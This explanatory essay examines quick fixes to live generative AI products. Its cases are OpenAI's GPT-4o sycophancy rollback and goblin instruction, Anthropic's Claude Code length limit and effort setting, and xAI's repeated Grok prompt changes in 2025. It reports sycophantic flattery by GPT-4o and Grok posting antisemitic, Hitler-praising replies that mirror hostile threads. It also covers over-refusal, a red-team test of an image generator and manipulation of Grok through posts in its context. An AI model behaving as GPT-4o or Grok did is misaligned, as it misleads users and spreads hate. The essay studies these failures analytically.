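# Quick fixes to deployed generative AI models and the new errors they can cause

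## How a deployed generative system is built and where a fix can be made

Generative AI models produce text, images or other media in response to requests. Most people use them through products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. When one of these products fails publicly, its developer often makes a quick fix, which is a manual correction to the live system made within hours or days, without a full new training run. The developer may add a line to the instructions that accompany every conversation, automatically change users' requests, block certain outputs, return to an older version, or remove a feature. Some quick fixes have caused new errors.

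Developers use quick fixes because they are short of time. A model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and changing them in the ordinary way means training again. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that one update to GPT-4o involved further training on example answers and then on scored ones, evaluation on test sets, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks, and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI didn't say how long this took, but it had released five major updates in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks, and a developer whose model's embarrassing failure is already in the news cannot wait that long. When the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on the Monday.

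The next model may also already be in training when developers find the cause of a fault. This happened at OpenAI, where successive models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff traced the habit to a reward signal in training and removed that signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause. For Codex, the company's coding tool, they added an instruction to reduce mentions of goblins.

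### The path of one request

A user of ChatGPT or Claude interacts with a model and the layers built around it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on intended model behaviour, lists memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement among the product's other layers. A developer can intervene at each layer, and the easiest way to see them is to follow a single request.

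Suppose a user types the request "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", x, into an image generator. The example comes from *Prompt transformation*, a page in Microsoft's documentation for its hosted version of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3. A language model rewrites the request before it reaches the image model. This step is request rewriting, R, and its result is a new prompt, R(x). Microsoft returns R(x) to the programmer in a field named "revised_prompt", so that anyone can compare it with x.

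Rewriting can do more than add detail. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the rewriting step also removed the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and specified attributes of people whom the user had left undescribed. OpenAI acknowledged there that such changes may alter a prompt's meaning. Where a product has no rewriting step, R(x) is x.

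The next part is the system prompt, s, which contains the developer's instructions and precedes the user's message every time the product calls the model. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps starts with one, which supplies current information and encourages certain behaviours, such as discussing topics factually. The model also receives context, c, which is whatever else the product attaches, such as earlier turns of the conversation, uploaded files, search results and stored facts about the user.

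The model M, with its weights θ, computes an output from these three inputs. An output filter, F, then checks what the model has produced and passes, blocks or replaces it. The filter may be a fixed list of words (a blocklist) or a classifier, which is a model trained to sort content into categories such as "allowed" and "forbidden". What the user finally receives is

F(M_θ(s, R(x), c)).

Real products are more complicated than the formula. Many also check the request before the model runs. In the image generator described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first refuses requests that break policy, a monitoring model then checks all text and images going into the generator, and the same monitor checks the finished picture. The checks before generation fit the notation if R can return a refusal instead of a prompt. OpenAI tested one of the two models in that release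 on prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. The model made an acceptable picture for 77.0% of them, the checks stopped another 21.9%, and 1.09% resulted in a forbidden picture being shown. A developer could therefore change the outcome for about a fifth of those prompts by changing the checks, without changing the model's weights.

R may also contain a model with its own system prompt. OpenAI tried several ways to make the descriptions of people in DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts more varied, including a second round of rewriting by another language model. The second round scored better in OpenAI's tests, but it added delay and complexity, so OpenAI launched with the simpler option of only adjusting the rewriting model's instructions. Editing a system prompt therefore changes R if the prompt belongs to the rewriting model.

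Finally, M's output is usually random. The same request can produce an acceptable answer and, a minute later, a bad one. Microsoft notes that rewriting varies in the same way. One good output after a fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix works.

### What each fix changes

Most fixes change one symbol in the formula. A rollback to an earlier version may restore several, because one release can include new weights, a new prompt and new filters. Switching a feature off removes the whole expression for that feature. The table's times for a system prompt and a rollback are based on OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, whose rollback took about 24 hours. The other times are rough estimates based on how much work each change requires. The table includes retraining for comparison. "API" means the interface through which other companies' software calls the model.

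| Fix | What changes | Typical time to ship | How easily undone | Users and products it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New line in the system prompt | s | Hours | Easily: delete the line | Every conversation under that prompt; often not the API |
| New rewriting rule | R | Hours, if the rewriter follows a prompt | Easily | Every request that passes through the rewriter |
| Correction to a source or stored memory | c | Hours | Easily, if a copy survives | Only requests that draw on that source |
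| Blocklist entry or new classifier | F | Hours for a word; weeks for a classifier | Easily | Every output that passes through the filter |
| Rollback | Any of s, R, F and θ | About a day | Easily, but the fault returns | Everyone on the newer version |
| Switching a feature off | The whole expression | Hours | Easily, but the fault returns | Everyone who uses the feature |
| Model editing (a small change to chosen weights) | θ | Little public record | By restoring saved weights | Every product that runs the edited copy |
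| Activation steering (altering internal values as the model runs) | The computation inside M | Little public record | Easily: stop steering | Every product that runs the model with steering |
| Retraining | θ | Weeks to months | Only by rollback | Every product that adopts the new weights |

The last column matters because a fix that reaches many users may still miss others who use the same weights. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that a single default could not suit them all. Anthropic states that updates to the system prompt in its apps do not apply to its API, and that chats with web search turned on use different versions of the prompt from the one it publishes. A developer who adds a line to one version therefore leaves the fault in place wherever the model runs with another version or with no system prompt.

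A prompt fix is easy to undo for the same reason. Along with its explanation of the goblins, OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the goblin-suppressing lines. Anyone who runs it gets the old behaviour back, because those lines never changed the weights that produce it.

### Three tests of a fix

A fix can deal with the example in the headlines and still be a bad fix. Three tests cover what a developer would want from it:

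1. It corrects the reported failure.
2. It corrects neighbouring requests that fail in the same way. Neighbouring requests are those close in wording or meaning to the one that failed.
3. It preserves behaviour that was already right.

A failure on the third test is a regression, meaning behaviour that was acceptable before the change and is worse after it. A common form is over-refusal, in which the product refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. The third test includes neighbouring requests that worked before the fix, and these are a sensible place to look for regressions.

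There is a trade-off between the second and third tests. Eric Mitchell, a Stanford researcher on model editing, gave an example in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Fix and Update Large Language Models?* (2023). Rishi Sunak had recently become prime minister of the United Kingdom, so a model trained earlier did not contain that fact. If an editor changes too few of the weights, the model may answer "Rishi Sunak" only to one exact wording of the question and give the old name when the question is paraphrased. The model may also answer "Rishi Sunak" when asked for the prime minister of India if the editor changes too many. Mitchell added a harder case, a question about the prime minister's wife, which shares little wording with the corrected fact but depends on it for its answer.

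The following invented example applies the tests to a quick fix. A customer asks a supermarket's cooking assistant how to get beetroot stains off a chopping board, and it recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, which releases chlorine gas. A screenshot of the answer spreads, and that evening the developer adds "bleach" to the blocklist, so that F replaces any answer containing those letters with an apology.

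The customer's question now produces the apology. The fix barely passes the first test, because the customer still has a stained board. For the second test, the developer collects 30 neighbouring requests about sinks, drains and lunchboxes that previously produced the same dangerous advice. The filter stops 11 of the answers. The other 19, which recommend vinegar together with "chlorine cleaner" or a product identified by its brand name, still reach the customer.

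For the third test, the developer runs 200 ordinary requests that the assistant used to answer well. The filter blocks nine of the answers. Several are bread recipes that call for unbleached flour, and one correctly tells a customer that bleach and vinegar are not safe together. These nine are false positives, meaning acceptable content that a filter blocks. If the sample is typical and the assistant answers 100,000 requests a day, the fix blocks 4,500 good answers daily. Most people who ask for the dangerous advice in different words can still get it.

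### Hot fixes, and the scope of a change

*Hot Fixing Software* (Hanna, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a review of 91 articles, defines a hot fix as an unplanned improvement that addresses a specific, time-critical issue in a system already in live use. It distinguishes this from a "hot patch", which is any update, urgent or not, applied without stopping the running program. *HotBugs.jar* (2025), a collection of hot fixes for research, requires that each fix address a single high-priority bug report, filed within 24 hours of a release and repaired quickly, in software that people use.

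An ordinary fix should be correct, break nothing that worked, and leave the code no harder to maintain. Hanna and colleagues observe that engineers relax these demands for a hot fix. They want the symptom gone quickly, skip much of the testing, and expect to replace the patch later. In *Hot Fixing in the Wild*, Hanna, Zamorano López and colleagues (2026) found that hot fixes in public code repositories also tend to be small and get little review. A quick fix to a chatbot fits this description well. This trade-off is reasonable as long as the engineer can tell roughly what the patch will affect.

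In conventional code, an engineer who changes a line can often search for the functions that call it and run the tests that cover them. The search can miss something, which is why conventional software has regressions too, but the line has a scope that tools can trace. With a language model, Mitchell told Stanford HAI, developers do not know which of the billions of weights cause a given mistake.

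A system prompt is readable, like code, but a developer can't look up what depends on one of its sentences the way they can look up a function's callers. The model computes each piece of its answer from all the text before it, including the system prompt. Changing one sentence of the prompt therefore changes an input to every conversation, including those that have nothing to do with the fault. Most answers may stay much the same, but the developer can't tell from the new sentence which ones won't.

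Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company added length limits to its coding tool's system prompt on 16 April 2026 to make answers shorter. The change was not a hot fix, and several weeks of internal tests had shown no regression. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April. A developer who writes a similar instruction overnight will have run far fewer tests.

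Changes to the weights can spread in the same way. OpenAI had limited the reward behind the goblin mentions to the model's "Nerdy" personality, an optional style for users. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose in that style and by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

The filter F is a partial exception. It acts on finished outputs, so a developer who keeps past outputs can run a new rule over them before release and count how many it would have blocked. The supermarket's developer could have found the problem with unbleached flour this way in a few minutes. This check doesn't work for a new system prompt because the old outputs came from the old prompt, so the model has to generate every answer again.

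## Changing the system prompt and default settings

A new line in the system prompt takes effect from the next message, because the product only has to send the model slightly longer text.

### How a line reaches unrelated conversations

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Because each token depends on all the text before it, the probability of an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, is

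P(y₁ | s, R(x), c) × P(y₂ | s, R(x), c, y₁) × … × P(y_T | s, R(x), c, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

The system prompt is part of the input for every word the model generates, so editing it can change any answer. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice about doses and its developer adds "When a user asks about medicines, recommend a pharmacist." The model receives this whole sentence as input even when a user asks about tax, and the answer stays the same only if the model treats the sentence as irrelevant. A small change early in an answer can also lead to larger ones, because each generated word becomes part of the input for every later word.

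The effect of an instruction also depends on the rest of the prompt. "Keep answers short" may do little harm in a prompt with no other rules about style. If the prompt also includes "Explain each step", the two instructions conflict, and the developer hasn't said which takes priority.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measured how much apparently harmless rules can reduce a model's performance. They collected problems in mathematics, question answering and programming that a model had already solved. From each correct answer they derived five requirements that the answer happened to meet, such as its length, a word it contained or the method it used. They then gave the model the same problem with the five requirements attached, which should not have made it harder to solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the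 21 models, solved only 91.4% of the problems again, averaged over the three subjects. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 76.3% and solved only 50.8% of the programming problems.

Chance explains part of this loss, since a model that solves a problem once may fail on a second attempt. To help separate chance from the effect of the requirements, Qi and colleagues tested six of the smaller models on mathematics problems padded to the same length without any added requirements. The models solved 93% to 98% of the problems again, three to eight percentage points more than with the requirements. The requirements therefore caused some of the loss, though less than the headline figures suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 96.7% on mathematics is within the range that padding alone produced in other models, so it is weak evidence of any harm.

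An earlier experiment found little harm of this kind. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) asked models to write short Python programs under one to six style rules, such as a maximum line length. The share of programs that passed their tests stayed roughly level as the number of rules grew. The results probably differ because style rules leave the choice of programming method open, while one of the five requirements in the later study prescribed it. How much a new instruction in the system prompt disturbs other work probably depends on how much of that work it constrains.

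### Claude Code in March and April 2026

A rule about length affects nearly everything a coding assistant writes. In April 2026, Anthropic added length limits to Claude Code. The company later blamed these limits and two other changes for weeks of complaints about the tool's quality.

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote at greater length than its predecessor. Anthropic believed that this made the model better at hard problems, but it also used more tokens. The company began adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before the model's release and tried to shorten the output through training, the way the product displays the model's reasoning, and the prompt. One new line in the prompt limited final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail" and the text between tool calls to 25 words. A tool call is a step in which the model uses another program, for example to open a file or run a test.

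Anthropic released the line with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, after several weeks of internal tests had found no problems. While investigating the complaints, staff ran further ablations, removing lines from the prompt and measuring the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

The company's post does not say whether the 3% is relative or in percentage points. A model that scored 60% without the line would fall to 58.2% if the drop is relative and to 57% if it is in points. The post also doesn't name the evaluation or say how many others stayed level. When a team runs enough evaluations, the score on one of them will fall by 3% by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models' scores fell on the same evaluation, but the figure is still little help in judging how much worse the tool became for an ordinary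 user.

Anthropic attributed the harm to the length limit "in combination with other prompt changes". Such a fault is harder to find than one caused by a single line. Removing each line of a 50-line prompt in turn takes 50 tests, but removing each pair of lines takes 1,225, and nobody will run that many before a release. The wording may also have mattered. The exception for demanding tasks covered only final responses, not the text between tool calls. That text becomes part of the context for the model's next step, so a strict limit may have deprived the model of useful notes. This is a guess, because Anthropic reported the drop without explaining it.

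Length limits can also improve answers. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) selected the 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems (7.7%) on which large models did worse than small ones, then told the models to answer in under 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points, while the small models' fell by three. But selecting problems that large models did badly on gave them unusual room to improve. The gap also did not narrow on one of the five problem sets, where questions required models to combine several sentences of a passage. A length limit will therefore seem safe to a developer who tests it only on tasks that suit short answers.

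It is also unclear whether Anthropic removed every instruction of this kind. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a Reddit user reported that wording such as "short and concise" was still in the prompt after the reversal. This is only one user's account, but it is compatible with Anthropic's, since removing one line about length leaves any others in place.

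The first of the three changes was to a default setting. Claude Code sends the model an "effort" value, which controls how long it reasons before answering. Some users of Opus 4.6 had found that at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Its own tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic notified users of the change within the product.

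Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first added a startup message and a selector in the interface to make the effort setting easier to notice, but most users stayed on the default, medium, even though they could have changed it at any time. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the change. It had found the harm in testing before it changed the default, unlike the harm from the length limit, but misjudged how much users would mind.

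The remaining change involved a coding error, so it isn't evidence about the dangers of editing prompts. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program kept deleting it at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test had missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

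The length limit in the prompt was live for four days, and the other two faults had ended before it began. It can't have caused the complaints of March. Anthropic's case is good evidence that a prompt line can pass weeks of testing and still do harm, but most of the trouble users noticed came from the effort setting and the bug.

### How adherence falls as instructions accumulate

A developer who responds to each public failure by adding a line to the system prompt will end up with a long prompt. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark built from the instructions of working AI agents, found that these instructions already averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints.

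Adding instructions to a system prompt can make a model less likely to follow all of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model follows each instruction with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it follows all n instructions is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 61% for 50 instructions, just under 50% for 69, and about 37% for 100.

Real models start near this curve and then fall well below it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five of the rules concerned structure, such as the number of paragraphs and the exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that broke no rules.

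| Number of rules | Simple model, 0.99ⁿ | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| 20 | 82% | 75% | 83% |
| 40 | 67% | 24% | 31% |
| 80 | 45% | 0% | 2% |

If the rules were independent, Sonnet 5's results would mean that it followed each rule about 99.4% of the time when given 10 rules and 96.5% when given 40. The added rules were all simple ones about words, so harder rules can't explain the decline. Some of the decline may occur because it is hard to fit dozens of required words into an essay of fixed length.

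The simple model assumes that each instruction's success rate stays at 0.99 however many instructions there are, and that these rates can be multiplied to give the rate of following them all. Experimental results contradict the first assumption but roughly support the second. Harada and colleagues tested models with up to ten compatible instructions. When they multiplied the success rates that each instruction had achieved alone, the result differed from the true rate for all ten by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead used the rates that each instruction achieved alongside the nine others, the difference was only two points. Adding instructions lowers the individual rates, sometimes drastically. In Harada and colleagues' programming test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed a limit on characters per line 97% of the time when it was the only rule and 2% of the time when there were five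 more.

The other assumption is independence, and it holds up better for instructions that are compatible. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 constraints at a time and discarded combinations that no text could satisfy. Failures on different constraints were almost uncorrelated. The average success rate per constraint, however, fell with the number of constraints k, approximately as

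72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each extra constraint thus reduced the success rate of all of them by about 8%. The rates start so low because many of the constraints, such as writing without a certain letter, were closer to puzzles than to the rules in a product. With seven constraints, even GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, satisfied every one less than half of the time.

Developers who write prompts in a hurry don't check whether the instructions are compatible, and a model's results on separate instructions then no longer reliably predict how well it follows them together. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew instructions at random from a pool of 22, including some that contradict one another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 96% of them when it received one at a time and 60% when it received 20. GPT-5-mini fell from 96% to 20%. The researchers also tested all 231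 possible pairs. Fifteen were logically impossible, such as a request for at most 50 words together with one for at least 150. Of the other 216, Sonnet 4.6 failed 26 significantly more often than its results on the separate instructions predicted. For example, it always succeeded when asked only to write exactly five bullet points or only to include a section headed "Assumptions", but it never succeeded when asked for both, although a text could easily contain both.

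The most disruptive instruction was to answer in JSON, a strict data format that software can parse. In one example with eight instructions, producing valid JSON led GPT-5-mini to break four of the other seven, and dropped instructions don't produce an error message. Adding a rule about overall format is therefore riskier than adding one about a single word. Some pairs of instructions, however, worked better together than apart.

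These results may overstate the problem for a real product. An answer fails if it breaks one rule out of many, and a user may never notice a missing heading. Many rules in a working prompt also apply only to certain conversations, so a model given 100 rules rarely has to follow all of them at once.

Models have improved very quickly at following the simplest kind of instruction. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Arize repeated the test in 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, and newer models included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 included 99% even when given 5,000. Arize sells tools for monitoring AI products and published this on its blog, but it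 first reproduced the older models' results to within about ten percentage points, which makes the comparison more credible.

Including a word is an unusually easy rule to follow, since adding one more word seldom interferes with the others. In Eliav's results, also from 2026, almost no answers were perfect at 80 rules. The two measures differ (Arize counted the share of words included, Eliav the share of flawless essays), but the kind of rule also matters. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) proposes a standard unit for such comparisons: a rule to replace one given word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, could follow about 37 of these rules with 95% accuracy. Developers can't yet convert the lines of an ordinary prompt into that unit.

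How well a model follows a rule also depends on where the rule is placed and how long the conversation runs. Eliav put the same 160 rules either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Gemini Flash followed more of them from the system prompt, Claude Haiku followed more from the user's message, and Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference, so the system prompt has no general advantage. Kutomanov cites an experiment with 50-turn dialogues in which adherence to even a single constraint fell by more than 11% from the first turn to the last. A rule that works in a developer's one-message test may therefore fail later in a long conversation.

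Rewriting a prompt that has grown unwieldy helps some models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 sort the instructions by type, merge those that overlapped and state which take priority when they conflict. With the rewritten prompt, GPT-5-mini's rate of following instructions rose by 11 percentage points, while Sonnet 4.6's did not improve.

### Telling a model what not to say

Many quick fixes take the form "never mention X", including OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins. Such instructions are awkward because the developer has to put the unwanted word into the model's input to forbid it.

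Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested prohibitions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. Rana prepared 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France, and instructed the model not to use that word. The model answered each prompt 16 times, for 40,000 answers in total. Rana also measured P₀, the probability that the model would give the word if nobody had forbidden it. Where P₀ was below 0.2, the model used the forbidden word in 5% of its answers. Where P₀ was 0.8 or more, it did so in 44%. A fitted curve describes the average:

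P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76·P₀)).

It rises from about 5% at P₀ = 0 to about 45% at P₀ = 1, although individual prompts varied widely around it.

The prohibition was still worthwhile for the most likely words, since it roughly halved their use. But across the 1,004 prompts with P₀ below 0.2, forbidding a word made it slightly more likely on average, by a little under one percentage point. In 942 of these prompts, the model's most probable answer obeyed the rule, and the prohibition lowered the word's probability by 0.02 on average. In the other 62, it raised the probability by 0.41. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) also reports a rebound after negated instructions, on about 5,000 prompts, but it measured word probabilities, not whole written answers.

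Rana's percentages don't apply directly to a commercial chatbot. The study used one small model, and the forbidden word was usually the correct answer to the question. A chatbot told not to mention goblins can nearly always say something else.

Other experiments found that prohibitions were among the instructions models followed most reliably. In a 2026 experiment by Mittal, described by Kutomanov, models had to obey formatting rules while solving a second task. Compliance fell most for rules about the end of an answer, by up to 50%, and hardly fell for prohibitions. Anand and Chattaraj likewise found that models kept avoiding "however" and question marks when given 20 instructions. These findings are compatible with the earlier ones if the result depends on how strongly a model tends to use the forbidden word, since most answers don't need a "however". But developers usually forbid a word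 because the model has been using it too often, so quick fixes are likely to target the words for which prohibitions work worst. For those words, Rana recommends checking the finished output. For others, Rana recommends wording the instruction without the forbidden word.

### The case for fixing the prompt

Despite these problems, the argument for trying a prompt fix first is strong, because a new line in the system prompt can limit the damage from a dangerous fault the same evening. If a cooking assistant is generating instructions for making chlorine gas, a 3% drop on some other task is acceptable for a week.

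A system prompt instruction covers related requests better than a blocklist can. "Never recommend mixing cleaning products" applies to brand names and paraphrases that the developer hasn't thought of, because the model responds to the meaning of the sentence. For the same reason, the instruction can also disrupt unrelated conversations.

Mistakes in a system prompt are easier to find and undo than mistakes in a model's weights, because anyone on the team can read the prompt, delete a line and measure the result. Anthropic's staff identified the length limit in this way and removed it four days after its release. If they had shortened the model's answers entirely through training, they would have had to restore older weights or train the model again. The fault would also have affected every product that used those weights. Instead, it affected only Claude Code and two related products, and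 not customers who called the model through the API.

This argument depends on somebody noticing that a line should be removed. When complaints about Claude Code first arrived, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. It has since promised broader tests for every change to the prompt. Anthropic could reverse the effort setting by changing one value, and it had measured the drawback before release, yet the lower setting remained the default for almost five weeks.

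## The repeated changes to Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok many times in 2025. Musk described several of these changes as fixes. Some did repair faults, but others altered Grok's politics, and one, by xAI's account, was an accident.

People can use Grok in its own app or on X, Musk's social network. On X, anyone can tag @grok in a post and receive a short public reply. The model's context then includes posts by strangers, some of whom are trying to make it misbehave.

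### Two changes without approval

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. In that reasoning they found an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed a former OpenAI employee for the line, denied that Musk was involved, and said xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, quotes him as saying that the employee thought the change would help. The line was probably meant to fix an answer that embarrassed the company's owner, but it introduced a new error by making the model disregard relevant evidence.

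On 14 May, Grok began bringing up the unfounded claim of "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball, animals and taxes. When a user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok discussed attacks on farmers and did not mention baseball. xAI said the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

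*Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* (Lee, 2025) reprints wording that apparently came from the modified instructions. This wording required Grok to reflect a certain perspective "even if the query is unrelated", which fits the baseball reply. One user suspected that the product attached this text to the context in a separate block, outside the main system prompt. If so, publishing the main prompt would not have revealed it.

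In the same month, Grok expressed scepticism that the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews. The prompts that xAI then published described Grok as "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*. That wording may have contributed to Grok's answer, though nobody has shown that it did. Similar wording returned to the prompts in July.

### The new instructions of early July

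In June, a user complained that Grok had called right-wing violence in America deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records that on 21 June he asked users to reply with "divisive facts" for training Grok. Some of the replies that Czopek collected falsely claimed that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of deaths. On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

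xAI then added two instructions to Grok's public prompt. One was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The other was to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that they were well substantiated. The Decoder places the second instruction by Sunday 6 July. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a non-profit that informs the public about AI, dated the change to the Monday in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. Both may be right, since eWeek reported several updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

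The *New York Times* later measured how such changes affected Grok's politics. Its reporters put 41 questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its API, using system prompts from different dates. This resembles an ablation, because the prompt could vary while the model stayed the same. When the reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when using the 16 May prompt, but named the left when using the 6 July prompt.

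By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. But on about a third, the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the *Times* report that FlowingData (2025) quotes. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Changing the prompt could therefore shift the political slant of Grok's answers overnight, but xAI had poor control over the direction.

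### The sixteen hours of 7 and 8 July

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game villain. Some of these replies were to users who had not asked for such material. xAI disabled @grok that afternoon, Pacific time. That night it removed the "politically incorrect" instruction, and Grok then replied only with images, as The Decoder reported. Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

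xAI gave a fuller account late on Friday 11 July, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints in part. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model receives its input. The update mistakenly attached a set of deprecated instructions, which are old ones that developers have retired but not deleted. They stayed active for 16 hours. xAI stated that the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

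xAI listed 11 instructions that had returned. Most were ordinary, such as replying in the language of the post. Staff ran ablations and other experiments to find the harmful ones, and they blamed three. The first was to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these three instructions sometimes led Grok to ignore its core values to make a reply engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread.

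Retired instructions can return because a product's software may assemble its prompt from several stored pieces. A piece removed from the current prompt may remain in the program, and a later change to the program can add it back. xAI said it evaluates changes to @grok before release, but it described in detail only its tests of new model versions, and this change didn't involve a new model. Afterwards, xAI deleted the old instructions, replayed threads that had triggered the bad replies, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

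xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts, but this had not exposed the problem. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he searched the history of the published prompts for the line about offending people and did not find it. xAI updated the collection by hand and may have omitted the line, or it may have retired the line before it began publishing. Either way, outsiders who read the published prompts could not have known that the line might return.

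### How a harmless instruction becomes harmful

An instruction to match the tone of a post is reasonable when the post is friendly, such as a cheerful question about a film. But when the post is a racist joke, racist language matches its tone better than a sober correction does. In the notation F(M_θ(s, R(x), c)), the instruction is part of the system prompt s and the hostile post is part of the context c. The harm comes from combining them, so a developer can't find it by reading s alone.

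Testing can miss it too, as an invented example shows. A developer tries a new tone instruction on two sets of 1,000 threads and counts the hateful replies:

| Threads | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| Hostile | 2 | 200 |

A developer who tests the bot only on ordinary threads will find no regression. If 1% of real threads are hostile and the bot posts 100,000 replies a day, the instruction raises hateful replies from about 2 to about 200 a day. The share of hostile threads also rises once people discover the fault, because some start looking for more examples. xAI said it disabled @grok because of "increased abusive usage".

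Grok's reply also becomes part of the context when another user tags it later in the thread, so one hateful reply makes the next more likely. The instruction to be engaging adds to the problem because it discourages dull refusals, which are often the safest reply to a hateful post.

Other changes may have given the posts still more influence. The blogger thezvi's *No, Grok, No* quotes a user who noticed that xAI had, about two days earlier, removed lines about treating X posts and search results with caution. A model told to match the tone of posts is easier to push towards extremism if it also relies on them more.

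### What the public record can decide

xAI was probably right that something specific to @grok contributed to the trouble on 8 July. The company said no other service using its models was affected, and thezvi also noted that all the reported trouble was in the public bot, not in private chats with Grok. A fault in the weights alone would probably have appeared in both.

However, the code change can't explain everything that happened that week. Fast Company (2025) describes an exchange that began on Saturday 5 July in which Grok claimed that Hollywood films were full of propaganda. When a user asked which group was responsible, Grok pointed to "Jewish executives". The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* says the technology site Gizmodo had reported on Grok's strange behaviour by Sunday, more than a day before the deprecated instructions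 returned. Yet eWeek reports that in June Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic.

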